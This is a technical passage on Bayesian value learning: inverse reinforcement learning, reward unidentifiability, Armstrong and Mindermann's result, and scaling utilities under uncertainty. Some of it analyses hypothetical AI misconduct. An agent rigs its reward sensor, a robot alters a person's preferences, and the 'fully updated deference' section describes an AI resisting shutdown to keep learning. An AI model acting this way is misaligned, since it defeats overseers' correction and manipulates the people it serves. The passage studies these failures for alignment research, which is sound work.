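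The formula also assumes that the assistant knows what else the owner could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) points out that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes a person can give any demonstration. If the box was too heavy for the owner to lift, her keeping it is no evidence that she wanted it. It may also matter whether she knows that someone is watching. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) uses this likelihood for an expert who is just doing a task, and treats teaching by demonstration separately. It assumes a uniform prior over rewards throughout.

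### Rewards as evidence

An agent could instead learn from a signal of how good a result was. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) starts from a prior $C(u)$ over utility functions. A person sees the resulting state $s$ and sends a reward equal to the state's true utility. The likelihood of a reward $r$ given $u$ is therefore 1 if $u(s)=r$ and 0 otherwise, so a single reward can rule out many candidate utility functions.

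This is efficient if people report their utilities exactly, but a mistake is permanent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) cites experiments in which people rewarded performance relative to what they had expected. An owner who gets 10 units of utility from an empty attic might send a reward of 0 because she expected it to be empty. The assistant would then give her true utility function a probability of zero, and no later reward could raise it.

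The agent may also interfere with the signal. Suppose the assistant has the 0.6 prior and can rig its sensor to show 10 whatever the owner sends. If it rigs the sensor and empties the attic, it will see a 10, conclude that she wanted the space, and count the result as worth 10. Planning ahead, it therefore prefers this to leaving the attic alone, although emptying the attic has an average utility of −2 under its prior.

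Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two predictions. The agent's model of the world says that the rigged sensor will show 10 with probability 1. Its prior over utility functions says that the owner values an empty attic at 10 with probability 0.6. Their agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. They prove that it then ranks actions by

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}\sum_u B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

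where $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$. For emptying the attic, this gives −2. The agent can still learn from rewards it actually receives, but it can't gain by choosing which answer it will get. This relies on the assumption that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. It also makes the choice depend on $C(u)$, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify that distribution robustly.

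### The state of the world as evidence

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, found evidence of human preferences where nobody had given instructions. In one example, a robot has to cross a room that contains a fragile vase. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests she has been taking care not to break it.

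To calculate the likelihood of the present state $s_0$, the robot considers every past that could have led to it and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(s_0\mid R)=\sum_{\text{pasts}}p(\text{past},\,s_0\mid R).$$

The probability of each past again comes from assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times and, if she didn't care about the vase, would have broken it with probability 0.1 each time, so that it would have survived with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Suppose also that she would certainly have avoided it if she cared. Finding the vase intact then raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.89.

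In simple simulated rooms, Shah and colleagues' robot learned to avoid the vase and to harvest apples after seeing two in a basket. When it saw a toy train running and one battery missing, it inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences are almost impossible to tell apart from that state. The method used a Gaussian prior over rewards, and the robot was given the relevant features and the rules of the environment. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used learned models in place of the supplied features and rules. Their method could reproduce a specific skill in simulated physical environments from a single state.

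When the vase stood far from Alice's route, the robot broke it. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the state of the room gave no evidence about whether she did. This result required the robot to know where she had started. If the robot thinks she could have started anywhere, then she would have broken the vase in some possible pasts, so finding it intact is evidence that she cares about it. What the robot learns about her values thus depends partly on its prior about her past.

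### What a complete record of behaviour leaves open

Even a correct likelihood and unlimited data may not determine the reward function. Suppose a woman walks to work through a park and past a café. In one model, she gets 0.9 units of reward from the park and none from the café. In another, she gets none from the park and 1 unit from the café, but that unit is worth only 0.9 when she sets out because she reaches the café one step later. Both models give the same probability that she will choose this route.

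Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out the general result, which econometricians and computer scientists both reached. Let $\gamma$ be the discount on the next step, and let $\Phi$ be any bounded function that gives each situation a number. Replacing a reward function $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$$

leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The change adds $\Phi(s)$ to the long-run value of every act available in $s$, so it doesn't affect how those acts compare. In the example, $\Phi$ is 1 at the café and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Kang notes that these are the only changes with this effect, and that more data from the same environment can't narrow them down. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for more general settings, and adds that the rewards are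 also undetermined in situations the expert never reaches.

If the café moves to the main road, the first model predicts that the woman will still go through the park, and the second predicts that she will take the main road. Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward for one act in each situation is known. If they set the reward for one act at the café to zero, they get the first model. As Kang says, this is a normalisation, which doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. But a planner can't use it to predict which route the woman will take after the move.

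A Bayesian could keep both models and weight them by a prior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that the popular choice, a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others. Suppose a traveller chooses between a hotel with one room and a hotel with two, and her rewards for the three rooms are independent draws from that prior. The best room is in the two-room hotel with probability 2/3, so the prior favours policies that go there before we observe her choice. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that make every policy equally likely. With independent rewards, such a prior would have to put more weight on high rewards for the single room than for the others, and more still if the other hotel added a third room. So making every policy equally likely can make the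 prior on the traveller's values depend on which hotels were available.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), uses no prior. Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, and the agent plans for the worst of those that remain. The paper also calculates how large the loss could be in that worst case, so a designer can judge whether she needs more feedback before using the result.

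New environments can often provide that feedback. Once the café has moved, watching the woman for a few mornings would show which model is right. This works because, under both models, she goes after what she wants.

### The owner who always does the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. An observer sees only her policy $\pi=p(R)$, meaning what she would do in every situation. To get from rewards to a likelihood, the observer has to average over planners:

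$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

Without a prior $P(p)$ over planners, the likelihood is undefined. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because there is a planner that produces the policy $\pi$ whatever reward function $R$ it is given.

Now let $-p$ be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy $p$ gives for its negative. If $p(R)=\pi$, then $-p(-R)=\pi$ too, since the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the attic's owner has kept a box of letters every spring for years. Three hypotheses each predict this behaviour exactly. She may be rational and treasure the letters. She may want them gone but be anti-rational, and reliably do what is worst by her own values. Or she may keep them from habit, with no preference either way.

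| Hypothesis | Utility of throwing the letters out | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, reward $R$ | −20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anti-rational, reward $-R$ | 20 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Habit, no reward | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

If her behaviour is slightly random, and each hypothesis gives probability $q$ to her keeping the letters in a given spring, then the posterior probability of the first after $n$ springs is

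$$\frac{0.5\,q^n}{0.5\,q^n+0.3\,q^n+0.2\,q^n}=0.5 .$$

The same holds for the other two. Watching her in other houses wouldn't help, because the three hypotheses agree about every situation.

With these priors, throwing the letters out has an expected utility of −10 + 6 = −4, so the assistant keeps them. If the priors are instead 0.3 for the rational owner and 0.5 for the anti-rational one, the expected utility is +4 and the assistant throws them out. Being cautious doesn't avoid the problem either. If the assistant guesses wrong, it does 20 units worse than it could have. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 10 whichever type of owner she is, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

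### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right pair

Researchers usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, consisting of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the pair fits the policy $\pi$, adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program that produces $\pi$, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$.

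The habit hypothesis comes close to that limit, since it consists of $\pi$ and a reward function that is always zero. A hypothesis on which the owner is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does also comes close. Adding two minus signs turns any pair into its anti-rational counterpart, so the counterpart is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures that count a program's running time, but these didn't solve the problem.

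"About as simple" here means within some constant number of bits. A gap of ten bits would still make a simplicity prior strongly favour one of these two owners, though which one could depend on the programming language. The greater difficulty is their conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a person has to specify each of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she will pay for wine less. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and even one person's view can change over time. If the conjecture is true and the gap is thousands of bits, a simplicity prior will give the reasonable pair almost no weight, and observing more behaviour will not change that.

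### When priors fail to wash out

Bayesians often reply to worries about the choice of prior by pointing out that people who start with different priors tend to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. For any two hypotheses and independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(h_2\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t\mid h_1)}{P(x_t\mid h_2)} .$$

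The product can outweigh even a large difference in the priors, as it did when the engineer steered around lava ten times. Theorems about priors washing out make this precise for hypotheses that keep predicting different observations.

For the owner with the letters, every factor in the product is 1. A designer with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and one with priors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 will make identical, equally well-calibrated forecasts of everything the owner does, but they will still disagree about whether to throw the letters out.

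Nobody would seriously assign a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that an owner always does the opposite of what she wants, but milder versions of the disagreement are common. A man who buys cigarettes every morning might want to smoke, might want to stop but lack the willpower, or might be acting from habit. Reasonable people give these explanations different weights.

### Assumptions that break the tie

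People often agree in their judgements of what others want. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation alone, about what others want and how rational they are. They hope that a few of these assumptions would let an agent infer the rest from data.

One candidate assumption is that people usually mean what they say about their wishes. Suppose the owner says that she loves the letters, and the designers assume that she would say so with probability 0.9 if she treasures them and 0.1 otherwise. The first designer's probabilities become 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the second's become about 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06, and both now want to keep the letters. This agreement depends on the designers' likelihoods as well as her statement, because the likelihoods exclude a thoroughly anti-rational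 owner. Speech is part of behaviour, so such an owner would also say the opposite of what she wants. The designers could also be trusting her statement too much, since people's reports about their own values change with factors such as the order of the questions.

How an agent reaches its decisions is also evidence of its values. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, and call because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because she has inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. The same act fits opposite rewards, but the two decision procedures differ in how they estimate her chances and in whether she calls when those chances are good or bad. Someone who could inspect Alice's procedure could tell which it was, as long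 as they had correctly identified which parts of it represent the cards, Bob and winning. Identifying those parts in a human brain requires further assumptions.

Researchers can also model particular biases, such as a tendency to put too much weight on the near future, and infer them together with the person's preferences. This works if the list of biases is right, but if it leaves one out, researchers may mistake a persistent error for a preference.

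A survey could show that nearly everyone shares a normative assumption, which would make it more than one designer's opinion. But showing that the assumption is correct would take an independent way of finding out what people really want, which a survey doesn't provide.

### Fully updated deference

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, an agent that can learn about people's utilities without deferring to them may have no reason to defer once it has finished learning. The essay *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

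Suppose an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions. If it optimises any one of them, the result is worth 1 by that function and 0 by the others, so a guess is worth 1/3 on average. It believes that people know which function is right, and that if they shut it down and pursue their own aims, the result will be worth 0.6. If these are its only options, it lets them shut it down. But if it can also watch people until it knows which function is right and then optimise that one, the result will be worth close to 1, so it prefers to stay on. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being shut down before it has learned anything.

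A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that watching people would tell it nothing about the right function. But the AI was willing to defer only because it thought people's actions track the right function, so it would no longer have a reason to defer. She might instead make it believe that people will do something fairly good by all three functions, so that their behaviour is acceptable but uninformative. But according to the essay, the AI could then probably find something even better by all three.

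Nor does it help if some of the uncertainty can never be resolved. In the example of the letters, averaging over the three hypotheses gives

$$0.5R+0.3(-R)+0.2\times 0=0.2R .$$

This is $R$ scaled down, so if $R$ covers everything the assistant cares about, the assistant acts exactly as if it were certain of $R$. If 0.3 and 0.5 were swapped, it would act exactly as if it were certain of $-R$. Whatever the agent can't learn becomes part of a fixed utility function determined by the prior.

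An agent might also change people instead of learning from them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that it should give a person whatever she wants after it has altered her. Say this probability is 0.02, and leaving her alone is worth 5 on either hypothesis. If the robot makes her want something very easy to provide, the result might be worth 100 on the unlikely hypothesis and 4.5 on the other. The expected value of altering her is then 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 4.5 = 6.41, which is more than 5, so the robot alters her.

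A defender of the Bayesian rule could reply that an agent with the right prior and likelihoods should stop deferring once it knows enough. If the true utility functions are drawn from its prior, the proof that no other policy does better on average applies, and shutting the agent down would on average make things worse. The essay accepts a version of this argument, that designers could let the agent act on its prior if they could write one that reliably led to the right values after updating. It adds that such a prior might be much simpler to write than the values themselves, but that as of 2017 no formal proposal for one had survived criticism.

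A designer needs the off switch because she doubts the prior, but the agent won't share her doubt just because it is uncertain about utilities. She could add the hypothesis that people reach for the switch when the agent's values are wrong, but the agent would then treat their reaching for it as more evidence, update, and trust the result. According to *updated deference*, to share her doubt it would have to believe that its conclusions will still be wrong after it has taken that belief into account. The essay compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a man in Damascus that he will have chosen wrongly whether he stays or flees to Aleppo. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the man's situation, but the essay leaves open whether any of them would make an agent accept shutdown.

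## Priors over preferences that have no common scale

Rescaling one candidate's utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it can change which option is best on average, as with the clinic's patients. If we divide the utilities of an owner who treasures her papers by ten, her loss from an emptied attic falls from 20 to 2. With the prior of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected utility of emptying the attic rises from −2 to 5.2.

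In *Loudness*, a technical note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) worked out how the lack of a common scale affects an agent that is unsure whose preferences, or which ones, to follow.

### Probability times scale

Suppose the agent gives each candidate $m$ a prior probability $P(m)$ and represents its preferences with a utility function $u_m$. Let $b_m$ be the utility of the worst outcome according to $u_m$, and let $k_m$ be the gap between the worst outcome and the best. Then $u_m=k_m n_m+b_m$, where $n_m$ is the same utility function squeezed onto a scale from 0 to 1. If $n_m(s)$ is the average of $n_m$ over the outcomes that strategy $s$ might produce when $m$ is correct, the expected utility of $s$ is

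$$\sum_m P(m)\,k_m\,n_m(s)+\sum_m P(m)\,b_m .$$

The second sum is the same for every strategy, so it can't affect the choice. Dividing the first sum by a positive constant doesn't affect the choice either. The agent therefore ranks strategies by

$$\sum_m L(m)\,n_m(s),\qquad L(m)=\frac{P(m)\,k_m}{\sum_{m'}P(m')\,k_{m'}} .$$

Fallenstein and Stiennon call $L(m)$ the **loudness** of $m$. Suppose one candidate has probability 0.8 and scale 1, and another has probability 0.2 and scale 10. The products of probability and scale are 0.8 and 2, so the loudnesses are about 0.29 and 0.71. If the agent has to choose between two options, each best for one candidate and worst for the other, it follows the second candidate, which it considers 80% likely to be wrong. In the attic example, where the only options are to empty it or leave it alone, the loudnesses are 0.43 for wanting the space and 0.57 for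 treasuring the papers.

A strategy can include asking questions and acting on the answers, so a utility function's scale also affects how much the agent will give up to learn more. An observer who sees only the agent's actions can't tell whether it assigns a utility function probability 0.2 and scale 10 or probability 0.4 and scale 3.75.

Loudnesses are positive and add up to one, but Fallenstein and Stiennon say that they have no epistemic interpretation. A loudness depends on how we normalise the utility functions. Suppose we add a house fire to the list of outcomes, with a utility of −1,000 under both candidate functions. The gaps between the best and worst outcomes are now 1,010 and 1,000, so the loudnesses become 0.60 and 0.40. They change even though nobody has learned anything about the owner, and the assistant still leaves the attic alone.

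The likelihoods still have their ordinary meaning. Rescaling a candidate utility function multiplies the weight of every possible world in which it is correct by the same number, so the probability that the owner makes a particular remark, given what she wants, does not change.

### What a perfect survey leaves open

Suppose the company has asked all 10,000 owners and knows that exactly 6,000 want the space. Emptying every attic is better on average if the other owners' loss is below 15 and worse if it is above. Two analysts could accept the survey and still recommend opposite policies, because a count of preferences doesn't measure how strong they are.

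The first of Demski's two conditions must therefore also require that each preference the world draws come with a strength we can compare with the strengths of the other preferences it might have drawn.

When the candidates belong to different people, some economists think the comparison is legitimate and necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that a planner ranking social alternatives may need welfare measures that are comparable between people. Fallenstein and Stiennon are more doubtful about the comparison when an agent is learning what another person wants. We use a utility function for her only because it describes her choices, so there is no canonical way to say that her preferences are twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another. They suggest that a designer might as well choose the loudnesses directly,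 since any prior can be turned into any set of loudnesses that is positive for the same candidates by choosing suitable scales.

### Giving every candidate an equal say

Moral philosophers meet the same difficulty when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. One answer is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, where choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option. This requires putting the theories on a common scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) examine scales built from statistics of the choice-worthiness values each theory assigns. They judge a scale by whether it gives theories that the decision-maker finds equally credible equal influence on the decision.

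Range normalisation sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 for every candidate. It is simple and prevents a candidate from gaining influence just because it was written with large numbers. The clinic used this scale for its patients. Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories, normalising separately for each decision. In the attic example, the two options then differ by 1 on either candidate, so emptying the attic has an expected utility of 0.6 against 0.4 for the alternative, and the assistant empties it.

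Normalising each decision separately can give an agent cyclic preferences. Suppose three equally likely candidates rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. When only two options are available, normalisation assigns 1 to each candidate's preferred option and 0 to the other. The agent therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by two thirds to one third. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this kind can produce such cycles. These methods also can't represent a decision as mattering more to one candidate than to another, as a decision about whether to lie might matter more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian.

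Normalising over all the options an agent might ever face avoids both faults, but then a few extreme options can determine the scale. In an example from the paper, Sophie could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If four family members count as four of the twenty billion lives in that range, saving them is worth 0.0000000002 on a scale from 0 to 1, while lying is worse than not lying by 1 under the absolutist theory. So Sophie mustn't lie, even if she gives the absolutist theory a probability of only one in a hundred million.

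Variance normalisation divides each candidate's numbers by their standard deviation instead of their range. With a hundred options, a candidate that gives half of them 0 and half 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. A candidate that gives one option 0, one option 1 and the rest 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Their ranges are equal, but variance normalisation makes the second candidate's differences about seven times larger relative to the first's. Variance normalisation would therefore reduce the power of Sophie's absolutist theory, which puts almost every act into one of two groups.

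Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments for variance normalisation. The first treats a theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives to the options, and measures the theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that values all options equally. With ordinary straight-line distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation of the values, but other definitions of distance lead to other scales, including range normalisation. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. If a tiny increase in any theory's probability should improve decisions by the same amount, as measured by that theory, then only variance normalisation works. If the increase should only be equally likely to change the decision, the result is a different method, which equalises the average difference in value between two options.

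*intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on an alignment forum, includes a scale that makes the gap between the best option and the average one equal across theories. That gap is what an agent choosing at random would gain by learning its utility function. But the scale can stretch a theory and its reverse by very different amounts. If 99 out of 100 options are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the gap is 0.01, while for the theory that swaps these values it is 0.99. Normalising therefore multiplies the first theory's utilities by a factor 99 times as large as the second's.

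Scaling theories by their variance also has a drawback, because someone has to specify how common each kind of option is. If a theory forbids half of the hundred options, its standard deviation is 0.5, but if it forbids only one, it is about 0.1. A designer who lists more kinds of lie therefore changes how strongly the theory counts against lying. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior over options, meaning her degrees of belief before any evidence. They note that a subjective Bayesian would treat this prior as a psychological fact about her, while an objective Bayesian would expect reason to constrain it. The disagreement about the status of the prior over utility functions therefore also applies to the prior that sets their scale.

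The aim of giving theories equal say is also open to doubt. A moral theory can't complain of unfair treatment as a person can, and if little is at stake in a decision according to a theory, perhaps the agent should represent the stakes that way. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say shows how theories really compare. They allow that a normalisation might instead be a rule for acting fairly, or a way of making decisions when no comparison exists. On that last reading, the scale is an engineered component, like a prior that nobody believes.

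Leaving scales out of the program doesn't avoid the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that standard preference learning, when it pools people with different preferences, implicitly uses Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it. Suppose 60% of owners want the space, so they rank emptying the attic first, moving the papers to the garage second and leaving them alone last. The other 40% treasure their papers and rank the options in reverse. Emptying then averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, the garage 1 and leaving the papers alone 0.8. Borda count chooses emptying, although the garage is better on average with the original utilities, at 3.8 against −2.

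### Comparing strengths directly

A designer could instead look for something that all the candidates value, such as money. Suppose an owner who wants the space would pay $100 to have the attic emptied, and an owner who treasures her papers would pay $200 to prevent it. Counting $10 as one unit gives the original utilities of 10 and −20. But if a dollar matters twice as much to owners who want the space, the utilities should be 20 and −20, which gives emptying the attic an expected utility of 4.

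Direct comparison can preserve real differences in stakes that statistical methods may erase, but its results depend heavily on where the theories are assumed to agree. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that if the two theories are scaled to agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real choice that affects population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's wellbeing by one unit counts eight billion times as much on the total view. If the theories are instead scaled to agree about worlds of $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism dominates.

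It can also let a theory that hardly anyone believes determine the decision. On a near-absolutist view, a life might have the same value as it does under utilitarianism, but a lie might be as bad as losing $10^{100}$ lives. Even if that view has only a one-in-a-million probability, each lie is as bad in expectation as losing $10^{94}$ lives. Some philosophers conclude that theories can never, or almost never, be compared, and reject maximising expected choice-worthiness for that reason.

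### Beliefs that bets don't reveal

Betting odds show what somebody believes only if the prize is worth the same to her whichever way the bet turns out. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, imagines a man with a paralysing illness whose wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is equally useful to her either way, she must think there is a 10% chance that he won't recover. But she might value money twice as much if he recovers, because they could spend it together, in which case her indifference implies a chance of 2/11, or about 18%.

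Leonard Savage's theory derives a person's probabilities and utilities together from her choices among acts, where an act $f$ gives a result $f(x)$ in each state of the world $x$. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows in one line why the choices don't determine the probabilities. If $p$ and $u$ fit them, and $q$ is any other distribution that gives every state positive probability, then

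$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(f(x))=\sum_x q(x)\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,u(f(x))\right].$$

So $q$ fits equally well if we rescale the utilities in each state to compensate. Savage's probabilities look unique because he assumes that a result has the same utility in every state, which no observed choice can confirm. In correspondence with Aumann, he called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

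The sum has the same form as the one that loudness comes from, with candidate utility functions in place of states. The assumption that results are worth the same in every state is especially hard to defend here, because the states differ in what results are worth. A designer who tries to find her own prior over the owner's utility functions by imagining bets will therefore get loudnesses instead of her prior, unless the prizes are something whose value to her doesn't depend on the owner's wishes.

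Baccelli describes two earlier solutions. Robert Nau would treat probability as a basic notion that people report. Jacques Drèze thought choices could reveal a person's beliefs about an event if she could influence whether it happened. Baccelli argues that such influence isn't always necessary, though his results depend on assumptions that go beyond expected utility. The designer of an artificial agent can also look for the probability in its program and read the number 0.6, but the agent's choices give no reason to call that number the probability rather than part of the scale.

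### Mixing belief and value within one agent

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework allows even more freedom. It gives every event, including the agent's own acts, a probability $P$ and a value $V$, which is the expected utility if the event happens. In *probability is real and value is complex*, Demski explains a geometric version that he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Let $Q=P\times V$. Both $P$ and $Q$ add for mutually exclusive events, so each event can be drawn as an arrow with coordinates $(P, Q)$, and its slope is $V$. Rotating all the arrows together keeps their slopes in the same order as long as every probability stays positive, so the rotated numbers describe the same preferences with different beliefs.

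In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right but doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds he is in. In L-world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Demski rotates the picture by 30 degrees, but subtracting half of $Q$ from $P$ is easier to follow and has a similar effect.

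| | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-world, goes left | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |
| L-world, goes right | 1/4 | −1 | 3/8 | −2/3 |
| R-world, goes left | 1/4 | −1/2 | 5/16 | −2/5 |
| R-world, goes right | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 2/3 |

Going left is worth 0.25 on the old numbers and 0.29 on the new ones, while going right is worth −0.25 and −0.22 respectively, so the traveller goes left either way. But on the new numbers, he gives L-world a probability of 2/7 if he goes left and 2/3 if he goes right, as if his choice of path were evidence about which world he is in.

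Demski takes this as a sign that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation. The freedom disappears if some events have arbitrarily high values and others arbitrarily low ones. Savage's axioms also exclude it, which Demski regards as cheating. A commenter objected that if the traveller already thinks his choice has no connection with the world he is in, the new numbers misdescribe him. That seems right, but it assumes we can know his beliefs apart from his preferences. Another commenter preferred to make that assumption openly and follow Jaynes, who justified probabilities by rules for consistent belief and added utilities afterwards.

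### Probabilities that answer to evidence

Beliefs are useful outside decisions because they also produce forecasts. With the prior of 0.6 and 0.4, the assistant should forecast that the owner will call the attic a mess with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Someone who put the loudnesses of 0.43 and 0.57 in the same formula would forecast 0.56. The company could check which forecast is better over many households without using utilities.

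Evidence also changes the probabilities but not the scales. When the owner makes the remark, the odds that she wants the space rise from 3:2 to 9:2, and the ratio of the loudnesses rises from 3:4 to 9:4. Both triple, so the ratio between the scales is unchanged. For the same reason, an observer who sees the assistant's choice shift after a single remark can't separate the probabilities from the scales without also knowing how often such remarks occur.

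Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that choice frequencies can reveal both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if the analyst sees choices under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other. One level is enough if the analyst already knows how signals depend on the state. Suppose the analyst knows the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3, and the assistant empties the attic only when the owner makes the remark, which happens in 66% of households. The prior must then be 0.6. This inference works if the assistant's prior matches the households it serves, so it is most useful for a prior that describes a population.

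Tsakas separates the two with a fact that the person cares about only as a clue. The paralysed man has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug, and his wife doesn't care whether he got it, given his state of health. She can therefore make some bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Suppose she puts the chance that he got the drug at 0.6 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Together with the 50% chance, these figures imply that she gives him a 0.4 chance of recovery without the drug. An owner's remark could play the same role for her utility function, but somebody would have to learn what she really wanted to settle the bets.

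Methods like these can show which scale an agent is using, since dividing a candidate's loudness by its probability gives its relative scale, but they can't show that the scale is a good one. If evidence eventually makes one candidate certain, the scale stops mattering, because that candidate's loudness is then 1. The owner who keeps her box of letters every spring never provides such evidence. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to her treasuring the letters and 0.3 to her secretly wanting them gone, it keeps them when each candidate has 20 units at stake. If the stake for wanting them gone is instead set at 40, throwing the letters out has an expected utility of 2. Watching her keep the box for more years won't show whether 20 or 40 was right.

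## Armstrong's model with a thousand unknown variables, and Demski's reply

If an assistant can't learn what its owner wants however long it observes them, its behaviour depends on what its designer wrote down. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that maximising expected utility can still work fine, as long as the designer accounts for all her uncertainty and knowledge. Demski was replying to this claim.

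He illustrates this with a model of 1,005 variables that people might care about. Each starts at 0 and can only go up. The agent knows that people care about five specific variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to invest, with diminishing returns. Investing 200 in a variable raises it to about 14, which fits a square root, so reaching a value of $v$ takes an investment of $v^2$.

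### Three objectives

Armstrong gives the agent three different objectives. If all the variables cost the same, the results are as follows.

| Objective | Each known variable | Each other variable | Expected mean of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Mean of the 105 that matter | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Minimum of the 105 that matter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

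An agent that maximises the mean of the known variables puts all its resources into them and leaves 100 things that people care about at zero. This is the Goodhart failure that Armstrong wants to avoid.

With the second objective, the agent doesn't know which variables are in the mean, so it can calculate only the expected mean. Each unknown variable has a one in ten chance of being included, so the agent raises the known variables ten times as high as the unknown ones. If the unknown variables are at $x$, this uses $5(10x)^2+1000x^2=1500x^2$ of the budget, and a budget of 1,000 gives $x=0.82$.

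Armstrong then makes between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning that they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. An agent that maximises the expected mean nearly ignores these. With 40 of them, it sets each at about 0.02 and the other unknown variables at 0.83, and the expected mean falls only slightly, to 1.15. (Armstrong reports smaller numbers, from about 0.13 down to 0.12, but the decline is similarly slight.)

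Armstrong thinks this result is still poor because human value is fragile, meaning that losing one important thing can ruin an otherwise good outcome. So he makes the objective the lowest of the 105 values. With 40 stiff variables, the agent now sets every variable to 0.62. He says this is much closer to what we would want.

### The forty costly variables

According to Armstrong, an agent with the minimum as its objective mostly neglects the stiff variables while there are few of them, and hopes that none of them matters. By the time there are 40, he says, it is almost certain that at least one does, so the agent has to protect them all. The probability that none of the 40 is among the 100 that matter is

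$$\frac{900}{1000}\times\frac{899}{999}\times\dots\times\frac{861}{961}\approx 0.0135,$$

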